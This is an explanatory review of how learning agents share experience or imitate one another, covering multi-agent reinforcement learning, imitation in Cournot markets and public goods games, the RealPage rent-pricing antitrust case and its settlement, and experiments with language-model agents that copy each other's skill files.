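weight = probability that the learner would choose the action / probability that the other agent chose it.

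The weight corrects for the records having come from another agent's policy. If the other agent chose an action half the time and the learner would choose it a tenth of the time, the record gets a weight of one fifth.

The experiments used four settings in which rewards were rare, with five runs each. In the hardest warehouse task, robots that shared records ended up making about 70% more deliveries than robots that learned alone, and about 160% more than robots that all used one network. In a hunt where at least two predators had to reach the prey together, the agents that shared records learned to catch it, while the other two groups learned nothing. In a battle from the game StarCraft, however, the agents that shared records learned to run away. Christianos and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration, because the agents start with different random weights, try different things and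 all learn from whatever one of them finds.

Sharing more data does not always help. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019) found no benefit when two agents exchanged randomly chosen records, but a more selective method cut the number of episodes needed by 51%. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023), agents shared only the records with the largest surprises, positive or negative. In a game where pursuers must tag a target from several directions, total reward after 800,000 steps was 454.5 with this method and 181.4 without sharing. Neither sharing every record nor sharing a small random sample brought a significant gain. Agents did best when they shared between 1% and 10% of their records.

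A simpler method is to train one network for all agents. Each agent uses a copy of the network to act on its own observations, and training adds up the updates from all agents' experience. This often works very well but makes it hard for agents to take on different roles. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that selective sharing did much better than a single network in the pursuit game, where pursuers need different roles, but worse in a game where a team of prey avoids predators.

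These experiments measure how fast and how well agents learn tasks in which an action that works for one usually works for another. Christianos and colleagues assume this explicitly, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues require that the environment respond to every agent in the same way. A Cournot market with identical firms meets Gerstgrasser and colleagues' requirement, but a rival's success can still mislead an imitator.

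### Shared records in the four-firm market

A simple calculation suggests that shared records alone would not bring back the spite effect. Suppose that firms in the four-firm market have no memory, each produce about q, and try small changes independently. Producing one more unit changes a firm's own profit by 99 − 5q and each rival's by −q. The output they settle at depends on which profit they try to raise and what they compare it with.

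| What each update uses | Effect of one more unit | Quantity at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's profit, compared with its critic's estimate | 99 − 5q | 19.8 (Nash) |
| The firm's profit, compared with the four firms' average in the same period | 74.25 − 3q | 24.75 (competitive) |
| The four firms' total profit, compared with an estimate of that total | 99 − 8q | 12.375 (collusive) |

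Shared records and a single network both normally work as in the first row. When a firm moves from the Nash outcome to producing 24.75, imitators copy it. A firm that trains on the record of that move instead compares the resulting profit of 367.5 with its critic's estimate of 392.0. The profit is 24.5 below the estimate, so every firm that receives the record becomes less likely to produce 24.75.

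A small change in the program could alter this. If a designer subtracted the group's average reward in each period to reduce noise, the firms would learn to raise their relative payoffs. Giving every firm the sum of the rewards would have the opposite effect and train them to collude. Christianos and colleagues summed agents' rewards in this way to run two comparison methods, which assume that all agents receive the same reward.

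The calculation leaves out memory and any link between the firms' experiments. Copies of one network that choose their experiments by the same fixed procedure might try the same quantities at the same time, which can make collusion look profitable, as the previous section explained. The effect of sharing only the most surprising results is also harder to predict, because those results are not a fair sample of what each quantity earns.

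### Learning by watching experts

An agent that watches others usually sees neither their rewards nor the reasons for their actions. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) tested whether reinforcement learners would use skilled agents in the same environment as a source of information. On a small grid, agents had to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. An agent always earned 1 point for its first tile, earned 1 for each later tile that came next in the order, and lost 1.5 for a wrong tile. Agents changed colour as they collected rewards, so a novice could see who was doing well.

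Ordinary reinforcement learners failed in every run, with or without experts present. They learned to visit one tile and stop, for a total of 1 point. Standard reinforcement learning scales each update by the rewards that follow, so an agent that earns no reward itself learns almost nothing from watching an expert.

The researchers then gave the novices a second task, predicting the next image they would see. Doing this well requires some grasp of how the expert moves, and the prediction errors change the network even when there is no reward. With this task added, the novices outscored the experts by the end of most runs. The novices waited while an expert searched for the order and incurred the penalties, and then followed the expert.

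The novices had learned when it was useful to copy. They still maximised their own reward and could stop following an agent that led them to low rewards. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong tiles, novices did not come to rely on experts. Novices that always trained with experts gradually lost the ability to do the task alone. The researchers prevented this in one agent by switching it to training in which 75% of episodes were solo, after which it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

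Following an expert on this grid does not use up the reward. In a Cournot market, a novice that pursued its own profit would have a reason to stop copying once copying lowered that profit. The experts in this experiment also already had the skill, so the results do not show what would happen in a group where someone must explore but every agent waits for another to take the penalties.

### Copying the best performer's weights

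In population-based training, many agents train at once, and a program periodically replaces low scorers' network weights with those of high scorers. It also copies settings such as the learning rate, with small random changes. Between replacements, each agent learns from its own reward, so the method combines individual learning with selection by rank.

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) applied it to two mixed-motive games. In each game, five agents drawn from a population of 50 collect apples for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow only where others are left nearby, so fast picking destroys the supply. When the program selected agents by their individual rewards, the group's total reward fell to about 0 in Cleanup.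 In Harvest it settled at about 400, the total a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.

Copying the highest scorer probably did not cause this failure through the spite effect. The agents met random members of a large population, so an agent that harmed its four opponents barely changed its rank among the other 49 agents. The earlier formula for four firms drawn from a shared pool gives a quantity of 20.05 for a pool of 50, close to the Nash quantity of 19.8. Agents that pursue only their own reward also tend to fail in such games, and Wang and colleagues did not report a version without selection, which would separate the effect of selection from that of pursuing one's own reward.

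They then gave each agent an added internal reward, which a small network calculated from every player's recent rewards. When each agent had its own reward network and the program selected these networks by individual reward, results were no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Cooperation returned when the program matched cooperative agents with each other, but only if the agents also had the internal reward. It also returned, even with random opponents, when all five players in a game used the same reward network and the program selected reward networks by the group's total reward while still selecting policies by individual reward.

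Wang and colleagues therefore changed the result by changing whose reward counted in the selection of reward networks. In a Cournot market, the same method would favour collusion at the buyers' expense if it selected networks by the firms' total profit.

### A ceiling on cooperation among imitators

The closest parallel to Vega-Redondo's theorem outside markets comes from the public goods game. Each of N players either contributes money to a common pool or keeps it. The game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Each player gets back r/N of their own contribution, so a selfish player gains by contributing only if r is greater than N.

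Suppose four players can each contribute 1, and r is 6. Every contribution then returns 1.5 to the person who made it.

| Contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | – |

A player who starts contributing always gains 0.5, for example by going from 3 to 3.5 when two others already contribute. But in every mixed group, players who keep their money earn 1 more than those who contribute. Individual learners have a reason to contribute, while players who copy the highest earner would all stop. Imitation moved firms away from the Nash outcome in the four-firm market, and here it leads players away from an action that is best for them whatever the others do.

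*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) proves a general version of this result for gentler forms of imitation. If every non-contributor earns more than every contributor in any mixed group, and random changes favour neither action, then on average at most half of the players contribute in the long run. The proof compares this game with one in which everyone always earns the same, so that copying favours neither action and half of the players contribute on average. When non-contributors earn more, players can only copy them more often, which lowers the share who contribute.

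The theorem covers two common models of imitation. In the Moran process, players copy others with a probability that rises in proportion to fitness, which depends on payoff. In the Fermi rule, a player compares payoffs with one other player and copies that player's action with

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (own payoff − other's payoff))).

With β = 1, a contributor in the example copies a non-contributor 73% of the time, and a non-contributor copies a contributor 27% of the time. Both players receive the same share of the pool, so their payoffs always differ by the amount contributed, whatever the value of r. Making contributions more productive therefore doesn't change these figures or increase cooperation under this rule.

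A player who instead compares their payoff with what the other action would have earned them finds that contributing raises it by 0.5. With the same formula, the share of contributors settles at 62%. Foster and colleagues show that two rules of this kind can exceed the ceiling. But this comparison does not solve a true dilemma. If r falls to 2, contributing lowers the player's payoff by 0.5, and the same calculation gives 38%.

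### Neighbours who copy each other

The ceiling applies when everyone plays in one group. If players sit on a grid and copy their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and do well, so imitation can support cooperation that would otherwise disappear.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, compared imitation with learning from one's own experience on a grid of 100 by 100 players, each of whom played the public goods game with four neighbours. The game multiplies contributions by a factor r and splits the total equally, so in groups of five a selfish player loses money by contributing whenever r is below 5. Some players who imitated their neighbours under the Fermi rule contributed once r exceeded 4.59, while Q-learners, who learned from their own payoffs, started to contribute at 3.29.

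Both groups cooperated at values of r where a single round gives them no reason to, but they did so differently, with the imitators forming clusters. When r is 4.6, five contributors playing together earn 3.6 each, while five non-contributors earn nothing. Players at the edge of a cluster may therefore see contributors who earn more than the non-contributors around them. Copying those contributors resembles copying someone in another market, because neighbours on a grid belong to partly different groups. Clusters gave only limited protection, and about 13% of players contributed at that value of r.

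The Q-learners formed no visible clusters. Each saw only whether most of its neighbours contributed, and players contributed mainly when most of their neighbours did not. With r at 3.3 and one contributing neighbour, a player earns 0.32 by contributing and 0.66 by refusing. But refusing tends to return the neighbourhood to a state where nobody contributes or earns anything. Learners sometimes contributed to avoid this, but only if they valued future rewards and had long memories.

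The difference in thresholds has several possible causes. The Q-learners knew the state of their neighbourhood and planned ahead, which the imitators could not do. The Q-learners also all updated at the same time, but this does not explain their advantage, because the imitators' threshold rose to about 4.80 when Zheng and colleagues made them update simultaneously too.

Older work on the prisoner's dilemma supports the same conclusion. In that game, two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies* reports that as the temptation to defect grew, cooperation fell quickly among players who copied the best earner but stayed stable among Q-learners. According to the paper, this is because Q-learners draw on all their earlier rounds and, unlike pure copiers, can try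 cooperation again after it has vanished from the network.

Reinforcement learning does not always make such a difference. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) found evidence in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* that games with fixed update rules can behave much like games in which Q-learners develop their own. Clusters also depend on who learns from whom. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that reinforcement learners on a grid benefited from local interaction only when they played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

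Wang, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas*, added a player's own past performance to an imitation rule and found more cooperation than under plain imitation. The more weight past performance had, the larger the increase. *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma* cites earlier research in which mixing a suitable share of reinforcement learners with payoff-based imitators also raised cooperation. These results fit Bergin and Bernhardt's finding that memory can keep imitators from reaching competitive outcomes, although the games and learning rules are different.

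### The missing market experiment

None of these studies put reinforcement learners in a Cournot market and changed only what the learners shared. Research on imitation in such markets uses simpler rules than reinforcement learning, as in the model by Ding and colleagues, where firms switch between imitation and best response.

The nearest evidence comes from pricing programs. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes a 2025 study by Han in which independent learners considered their relative performance when they replayed past experience. Those that tolerated doing worse than others tended towards prices above the Nash level, while those more averse to it tended towards the Nash price. The direction of this effect agrees with the theory, but the theory also predicts that imitators in a market with differentiated products will price below the Nash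 level, and the summary of Han's results does not mention prices that low.

A small market would be enough to test the effect of sharing directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates two firms that choose whole quantities from 0 to 9, with a price of 10 minus total output and a unit cost of 1. Q-learners without memory, each learning alone, produced 2.95 on average, close to the Nash quantity of 3. A researcher could rerun the simulation with pooled records, then with one shared table of estimates, and then with a rule that regularly replaces the lower earner's table with the higher earner's.

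If the reasoning above is right, firms that pool records or share a table should still produce about 3. Pure imitators in this market would end up at 4 or 5, so firms that copy the higher earner's table should produce more than 3, and their output should rise the more often they copy. Copying tables from firms in separate markets should bring output back towards 3.

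## Rental pricing software that pools competitors' data

Competing landlords in the US have already pooled their records on a large scale. Many of the largest have set rents with software from RealPage, a Texas company that, by its own estimate, held at least 80% of the market for such software. In August 2024 the US government sued RealPage, alleging that it helped landlords align their rents. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) contains the amended complaint, the most detailed public account of how the software worked. RealPage settled without a trial or any admission, so the complaint gives only the government's side.

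### What landlords supplied

The complaint mainly concerns two related programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which together priced about 3 million apartments. Landlords who used them gave RealPage a record of every lease, updated each night, with the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and the apartment's features. The landlords also reported how many people had visited or applied. A rival could have found asking rents on public websites, but not the rents tenants had agreed to pay or the terms of renewals.

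RealPage added records from customers of its other products, which brought the total to more than 16 million apartments. It also made over 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents and vacancies. Landlords knew that the data served their competitors too. A director at Greystar, the largest US property manager, testified that she understood all users' data went into a single pool.

### From the records to a rent

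RealPage trained its AIRM program on millions of leases and applications and retrained it three or four times a year. Every night, AIRM recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building).

The software first picked out similar buildings nearby and used their leases to work out a range of market rents. It could recommend a rent above this range but never below it. It then compared the building's leasing with a forecast, and recommended a change if leasing was ahead or behind. Even when leasing was on track, it recommended an increase if rivals' rents had risen, so that the building kept its position in the market. It set the size of a change by estimating how many renters the building would gain or lose at each rent, based on leases from the building and its rivals.

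After the landlord chose a rent for the floor plan, the program set the rent for each apartment. It raised the rent on leases that would end when many apartments were due to become vacant, but never lowered it on leases that would end when few were. RealPage strongly recommended a setting that also counted rivals' expiring leases in this step, so rivals' data could affect the rent even if the landlord had rejected the program's recommended rent for the floor plan.

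### How often landlords followed it

Property managers could accept many recommendations at once, but had to justify each rejection in writing. If a RealPage adviser disagreed with the reason, the dispute went to the manager's superior. Landlords could also have recommendations accepted automatically, by default for changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week.

Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set rents for new leases within 1% of the software's recommendation 40–50% of the time. Nearly 60% of rents were within 2.5% of it, and more than 85% were within 5%.

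RealPage replied in June 2024, before the federal suit, that its customers set their own prices. It also argued that customers accepted fewer recommendations than the press had claimed, that it recommended cuts as well as increases, and that it never advised anyone to keep apartments off the market (Inman, 2024). *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a news report that put the acceptance rate at 80–90%, but the government's figures support RealPage's claim that the rate was lower than the press had reported.

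The 85% figure is weak evidence of influence. A landlord who ignored advice to raise the rent by 3% and left it unchanged would still be within 5% of the recommendation. But acceptance rates also leave out the adjustments the program later made to individual apartments.

### Why pooling is not imitation

In the four-firm market from the earlier sections, a firm that raises its output above the Nash level earns more than its rivals, so imitators copy it. A single system that maximised the four firms' total profit would instead account for the rivals' losses of 59.4 per extra unit and cut output to the collusive level.

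A system that pools data need not do this. It could use everyone's records only to predict demand for each building and then recommend the rent that is best for that building alone. The recommendation depends on whether the system estimates how many renters a building would lose if it raised its rent alone, or how many it would lose if competing buildings raised theirs too. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses 3.26% of its renters if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but that if all the apartment buildings in their data do so, they lose only 1.30%.

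A program might answer the second question by accident. When one program sets the rents of competing buildings, those rents tend to rise together, so few renters leave any one building. If the program treats each building as a separate case, it will estimate that renters hardly respond to price. Calder-Wang and Kim list such errors among several possible causes of high rents. Independent pricing programs can make the same error when their price experiments coincide.

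Part of RealPage's method was to raise a building's rent when rivals' rents rose. Because this part followed rivals' rents and not their profits, it was closer to the matching that helped students in Santa Cruz collude than to imitate-the-best.

### What a software developer would design

A developer earns its money from fees, so it may want different prices from those that a landlord would choose. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, worked out which pricing rule such a developer would sell. Each market in the model has two firms with slightly different products. A firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

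quantity = a − b × p₁ + d × p₂.

Here a is the strength of demand, which changes often, and b is larger than d. A firm with the software can adjust its price to a, while a firm without it has to choose one price for average demand. The developer can charge only a fixed fee, not a share of profits, and its software cannot behave differently when the rival has it too. Harrington imposes these two limits because a developer without them could run a cartel. Firms cannot alter the software.

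A firm will pay at most the difference between its profit when both firms have the software and its profit if it stays out while its rival has it. The developer therefore wants its customers to earn a lot and outsiders to earn little. Raising the average price would be a mistake, because an outsider could profit by undercutting it. But an outsider's profit depends only on its rival's average price, so the developer can make the price swing more with demand without making it more attractive to stay out. If demand varies enough, the best rule for the developer is

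price = (μ + bc) / (2b − d) + (a − μ) / (2(b − d)),

where μ is average demand and c is the cost of one unit. For a firm that designed its own software, the second denominator would be 2b − d, so its price would respond less to demand. The table uses Harrington's example, in which b is 1, d is 0.6, c is 10 and demand varies between 80 and 120.

| Demand | Price with each firm's own software | Price with the developer's software | Price that maximises joint profit |
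|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64.3 | 53.6 | 105 |
| 100 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 130 |
| 120 | 92.9 | 103.6 | 155 |

Buyers are worse off with the developer's software even though the average price is the same, because the price is highest when they want the product most. In this example, the firms gain less than 1% of profit before the fee. If demand hardly varies, the developer designs its software for only one firm in each market. That firm then charges a higher average price, which leads its rival to charge more as well.

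Harrington's model fits RealPage only in part, because the software in it does not pool rivals' data. RealPage also knew which buildings used its software. In the model, a developer that could act on such knowledge could set the price that maximizes joint profit whenever both firms were customers.

### The evidence on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the effects of coordination from those of better demand tracking. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and when they had started. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, about a third of which had rents set with such software.

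Calder-Wang and Kim first compared users of the software with non-users among buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. Users charged lower rents and filled more apartments in the recession of 2008–2010, but charged higher rents and had more vacancies in the recovery of 2014–2016. Calder-Wang and Kim regard the recession result as strong evidence that landlords using the software respond to demand faster than other landlords do. The result also supports RealPage's claim that the software recommends rent cuts as well as increases. But it doesn't show that renters benefit overall, because in Harrington's model the software developer would also cut prices sharply when demand is weak, and buyers are still worse off.

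The second comparison was between neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Strong local demand does not explain this pattern, because it would have filled apartments as well as raised rents, but higher costs could explain it.

To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a model of renters' choices in ten cities. They used it to calculate the profit margin each building would set if every owner maximised its own profit, and the margin it would set if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each margin from the rent gives an implied cost. If the assumption behind a margin is correct, unexplained changes in the implied cost should be unrelated to things that affect margins but not costs, such as how similar rival buildings are.

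For 2009–2017, the joint-profit model fitted better, with test statistics of 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing program that RealPage bought in December 2017. Values above 1.96 are statistically significant. The test found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. For 2018–2019, when RealPage owned both programs, the statistic for full coordination among all users was 1.48, which is not significant.

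The result for LRO complicates the case against pooled data. According to the Department of Justice, LRO relied mainly on information about competitors that landlords entered themselves, much of it from public websites. If it worked the same way before 2018, its users' rents looked coordinated without a pool of private leases. In that case, either shared software is enough to produce that pattern, or the test detected something else that users had in common.

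For 2019, the calculated margin per apartment is about $25 a month higher if landlords maximize their joint profit than if each maximizes its own. The $25 is not a measured rise in rents. Calder-Wang and Kim apply it to 4.2 million apartments and report a total of $1.5 billion a year, but their figures multiply out to about $1.25 billion. They consider their estimate a lower bound because landlords without the software probably raised rents in response.

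The test can only show which of two models fits the data better, and the researchers never saw the software's code. Their data also end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, so they provide little evidence about the program at the centre of the complaint.

Other economists have asked why the estimate is not larger. PYMNTS describes work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol that suggests fixed capacity as a reason. When nearly every apartment is full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to rivals because they have little room, so landlords have less to gain from coordinating.

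Sharing information can also change rents without coordination. If landlords learn from one another's leases that demand is strong, each may raise its rent for its own benefit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, set out to separate this effect from collusion. Real Estate News (2026) reported that RealPage's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, blames high rents on a housing shortage. A shortage and coordination could both be raising rents, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

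### Legal limits on pooled data

RealPage and the federal government agreed on a settlement in November 2025. It involves no damages, and a federal court may approve it after a 60-day period for public comment. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between training a model and using it to recommend rents. Its main limits, most of which start 180 days after the court enters an accompanying order, are these:

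- **Recommending rents.** The software may not use private data from other owners' buildings. A building with less than two years of records may borrow another owner's data if its own owner has nothing comparable, but only from a different metropolitan area.
- **Training.** Other owners' private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in force. Data on their rents may train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.
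- **Location.** Models trained on such data may not distinguish areas smaller than a state.
- **Features.** Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the market range as far as they can rise above it. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make rejecting them harder.

A monitor would check compliance for three years, and the judgment would last seven years unless the government ended it after four or the court extended it.

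These rules stop the software from responding to what nearby rivals have just charged. The exception for new buildings resembles copying someone in the same position in another market. In the earlier experiment, that kind of copying produced less distortion than copying a rival. The judgment also forbids RealPage from giving competing owners in one metropolitan area the same artificial demand curve, which could lead them to set similar rents.

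The terms still allow one company to recommend rents to many competitors. The developer in Harrington's model makes prices swing too much without using any rival's data, so limits on data alone would not prevent that harm. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project objected that landlords can fix prices with public data too, Common Dreams reported. RealPage said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned.

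The settlement leaves states and cities free to set stricter rules and does not bind state attorneys general who have not settled. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence have banned rent-setting algorithms, according to the University of Florida.

In a private suit by renters, the court declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal price fixing and chose the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the harm to competition against any benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons, including that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had handed over only part of their pricing decisions. How often landlords followed the recommendations therefore matters legally as well as economically.

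## Language-model agents that copy each other's skills and outputs

Language-model agents often learn from each other without competing, unlike the landlords who fed their leases into one program and competed for the same renters. If an agent that fixes software for one company copies a method from an agent at another company, the method still works just as well for the agent it came from. The spite effect therefore cannot arise, and this resembles copying a firm in the same position in another market. Copying can still harm the group, because agents that copy may stop looking for better methods.

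Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested whether language-model agents gain from seeing each other's work when doing so uses up tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Each agent had one token budget for searching alone, studying others and doing its task, and it earned rewards only for its own results.

### Ten agents and 25 options

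In the simpler of two experiments, ten agents chose among the same 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average payoff, and individual payoffs varied randomly around it. Before choosing, an agent could look up one peer's choice and payoff from the previous round. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for the lookup and the choice combined, and it earned nothing if it ran out before choosing.

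A simple algorithm earned more when it could consult peers. It used the "upper confidence bound" rule. This rule, described earlier for pricing programs, favours options with high past payoffs or few trials. One version of the algorithm learned alone. Another first used the rule to decide whether to consult a peer, and which one, then used it again to choose an option. Over 100 rounds, the version with peers earned 25.7 more per agent, mainly because it found good options sooner.

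Jha and colleagues then ran three small language models on the same eight sets of payoffs, with and without access to peers. The table shows how access changed the results.

| Model | Total reward | Reward per token | Reward per round at equal token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% | +0.14 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% | +0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% | −1.24 |

None of the models clearly gained from having peers. All three earned less per token, but only GPT-OSS's drop remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much as they did without peers but used more tokens. None of the differences at equal cost was significant.

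The algorithm's success proves that peers' results contained useful information. But the algorithm consults peers without using tokens, so its success doesn't prove that the information was useful enough to justify the tokens the language models used to get it.

The agents failed even though they mostly copied good options. When GPT-OSS agents chose a copied option, it was better than the best one they had found themselves in 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible. But once agents could see a good option, they gathered on it and stopped trying others, so groups with peers soon used far fewer different options than groups without. Agents also used tokens deciding whether and whom to watch. Qwen agents completed a choice in 98% of rounds when alone, but in only 81% with peers.

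Jha and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem in groups with and without peers. Reserving half of the budget for the final choice raised the completion rate of Qwen agents with peers by about 20 percentage points. To force exploration, they blocked copying in a random 15% of turns and made the agent choose an option it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS agents with peers then used a wider range of options.

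Each remedy fixed the problem it targeted, but neither made agents with peers reliably better than solo agents that received the same treatment. Forced exploration helped Ministral's solo agents more, raising their reward by 1.03 per round, compared with 0.33 for agents with peers. Under this rule, the agents with peers also left more of their choices incomplete. So besides knowing good options and having enough tokens, the agents had to judge when a peer's discovery was good enough to stop searching.

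### Why copying can leave a group no better off

Researchers who study cultural evolution have long known that copying can reduce exploration. Rogers (1988) used a thought experiment in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* to show that natural selection can favour ways of learning from others that bring no overall benefit.

*Model 18*, an online tutorial on simulating social learning, illustrates the argument with numbers. In each generation, individual learners test a behaviour and have a 50% chance of finding the right one. If the right behaviour earns 100 points and testing subtracts 20, they average 30 points. Copiers lose no points and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. But in each generation the environment has a 10% chance of changing, which makes every earlier behaviour wrong.

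A single copier among individual learners earns 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date. If s is the share of the group that copies, then in the long run

copier's average payoff = 45 × (1 − s) / (1 − 0.9 × s).

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 45.0 | 30 | 30.0 |
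| 50% | 40.9 | 30 | 35.5 |
| 83.3% | 30.0 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 95% | 15.5 | 30 | 16.2 |

Learners who earn more leave more offspring, so copying spreads as long as copiers earn more than individual learners. It stops spreading when 83.3% of the group copies. Everyone then earns 30, the same as in a group with no copiers, a result known as Rogers's paradox. The group would do best if a little over half of its members copied, but individual learners could then still earn more by switching to copying. Copiers overuse other people's exploration and waste the gains from it, just as fishers with open access to a fishery overuse the fish.

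Rogers's model does not exactly fit the experiment with 25 options. The experiment's payoffs never changed, and Rogers argued that copying does benefit the group in an unchanging environment, because a right answer stays right. The model also has only right and wrong behaviours, whereas the agents faced 25 different payoffs and could settle on a good option before anyone found the best one. In both cases, though, an agent has no reason to consider the value of its exploration to others.

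Another experiment by Jha and colleagues is closer to the model. Agents could choose from an effectively unlimited number of options, and all three language models found fewer options on their own when they could watch peers. Even so, GPT-OSS earned about 0.8 more per round with peers when payoffs were fixed. This gain shrank to 0.05 when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and disappeared when they changed every 10. The estimates are imprecise, but the pattern matches the model's prediction that copied knowledge loses value when the environment changes.

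### Copying first and checking afterwards

Most replies to the paradox drop the assumption that a learner either always copies or never does. Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed "critical" learners, who copy first and test a behaviour for themselves only if the copied one turns out to be wrong. Under the rules of *Model 18*, each member of a group of only critical learners earns about 87, compared with 30 for an individual learner. Critical learners test only when they need to, and right answers accumulate until the next change.

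This solution assumes that learners can tell whether a copied behaviour works without spending time or effort. That is reasonable for someone who feels ill after eating what a neighbour eats, but a language-model agent may need many trials to find out whether a new procedure is better. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the argument to people who learn from AI systems that in turn learn from people, and also stresses that people need to judge when it is sensible to learn from the system.

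*When does selection favor learning from the old?* extends the model to several age groups, but pure copying still does not raise the group's average payoff. The paper cites earlier theory that culture benefits a population only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several laboratory studies found that people copied others less than would have maximized their earnings. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes mixed evidence on whether people explore less when they can watch others. A group's exploration therefore depends on how its members decide when to copy, and those decisions may differ between people and language models, and among models.

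### Skills that agents can rewrite

The 25 options were fixed, so agents could spread good choices but not improve them. In their main experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents share skill files, written instructions that an agent reads before a task. An agent can copy such a file, improve it and pass it on without changing the underlying model.

The task was to write answers that met several requirements a program could check. Groups of five agents learned for 49 rounds on 100 training examples, and the researchers tested their skills on 200 others. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one on the training examples, or leave its skills unchanged. Agents with peers could also copy the skill a peer had last used. The experiment used two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, with six groups of each model in each condition.

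The table compares groups that could copy with groups that could not. Accuracy is the share of test answers that met every requirement.

| | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds spent copying | 8% | 36% |
| Accuracy, averaged over the run | +1.3 points | +0.2 points |
| Accuracy at the end | +1.0 points | −0.6 points |
| Accuracy at equal learning cost | +1.0 points | +0.1 points |
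| Tokens spent on learning | −1.7 million | −17.3 million |

GLM agents found useful skills sooner with peers, but solo GLM agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents with peers used about a third fewer learning tokens than solo agents and were about as accurate. With both models, agents with peers were not clearly more accurate than solo agents that had used the same number of learning tokens.

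Agents can use fewer tokens without learning better. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a student who scores 80% after five hours of study and 82% after ten, and another who learns from a friend and stops after five hours with 80%. The second student has a higher score per hour, but both had the same score after five hours. The GPT-OSS agents used fewer tokens partly because they copied instead of revising. Every revision required a test on all 100 training examples, while a copied skill came with the score its previous user had already measured.

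### One or two origins

Agents built on each other's work. At the end of the experiment, 83% of the skills in use among GPT-OSS agents and 57% among GLM agents had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. But the skills came from few original ideas. Jha and colleagues traced each skill back to the first revision of the file that all agents started with. In groups with peers, the five skills in use at the end came from one such revision for GPT-OSS and an average of 2.3 for GLM, compared with 4.8 and 5 in groups without peers.

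Agents that cannot copy will keep almost five separate origins, so the contrast alone is not evidence of harm. The narrower groups were also not significantly less accurate at the end. But a group descended from one idea may no longer be able to find improvements that would have started from another, and 49 rounds on one kind of task may be too short for that loss to appear.

The agents were not very selective about whom they copied. Both models mostly copied the peers listed first, although those peers did not have higher scores. The order of the list never changed, so the researchers could not tell whether the agents preferred those particular peers or just whichever names came first.

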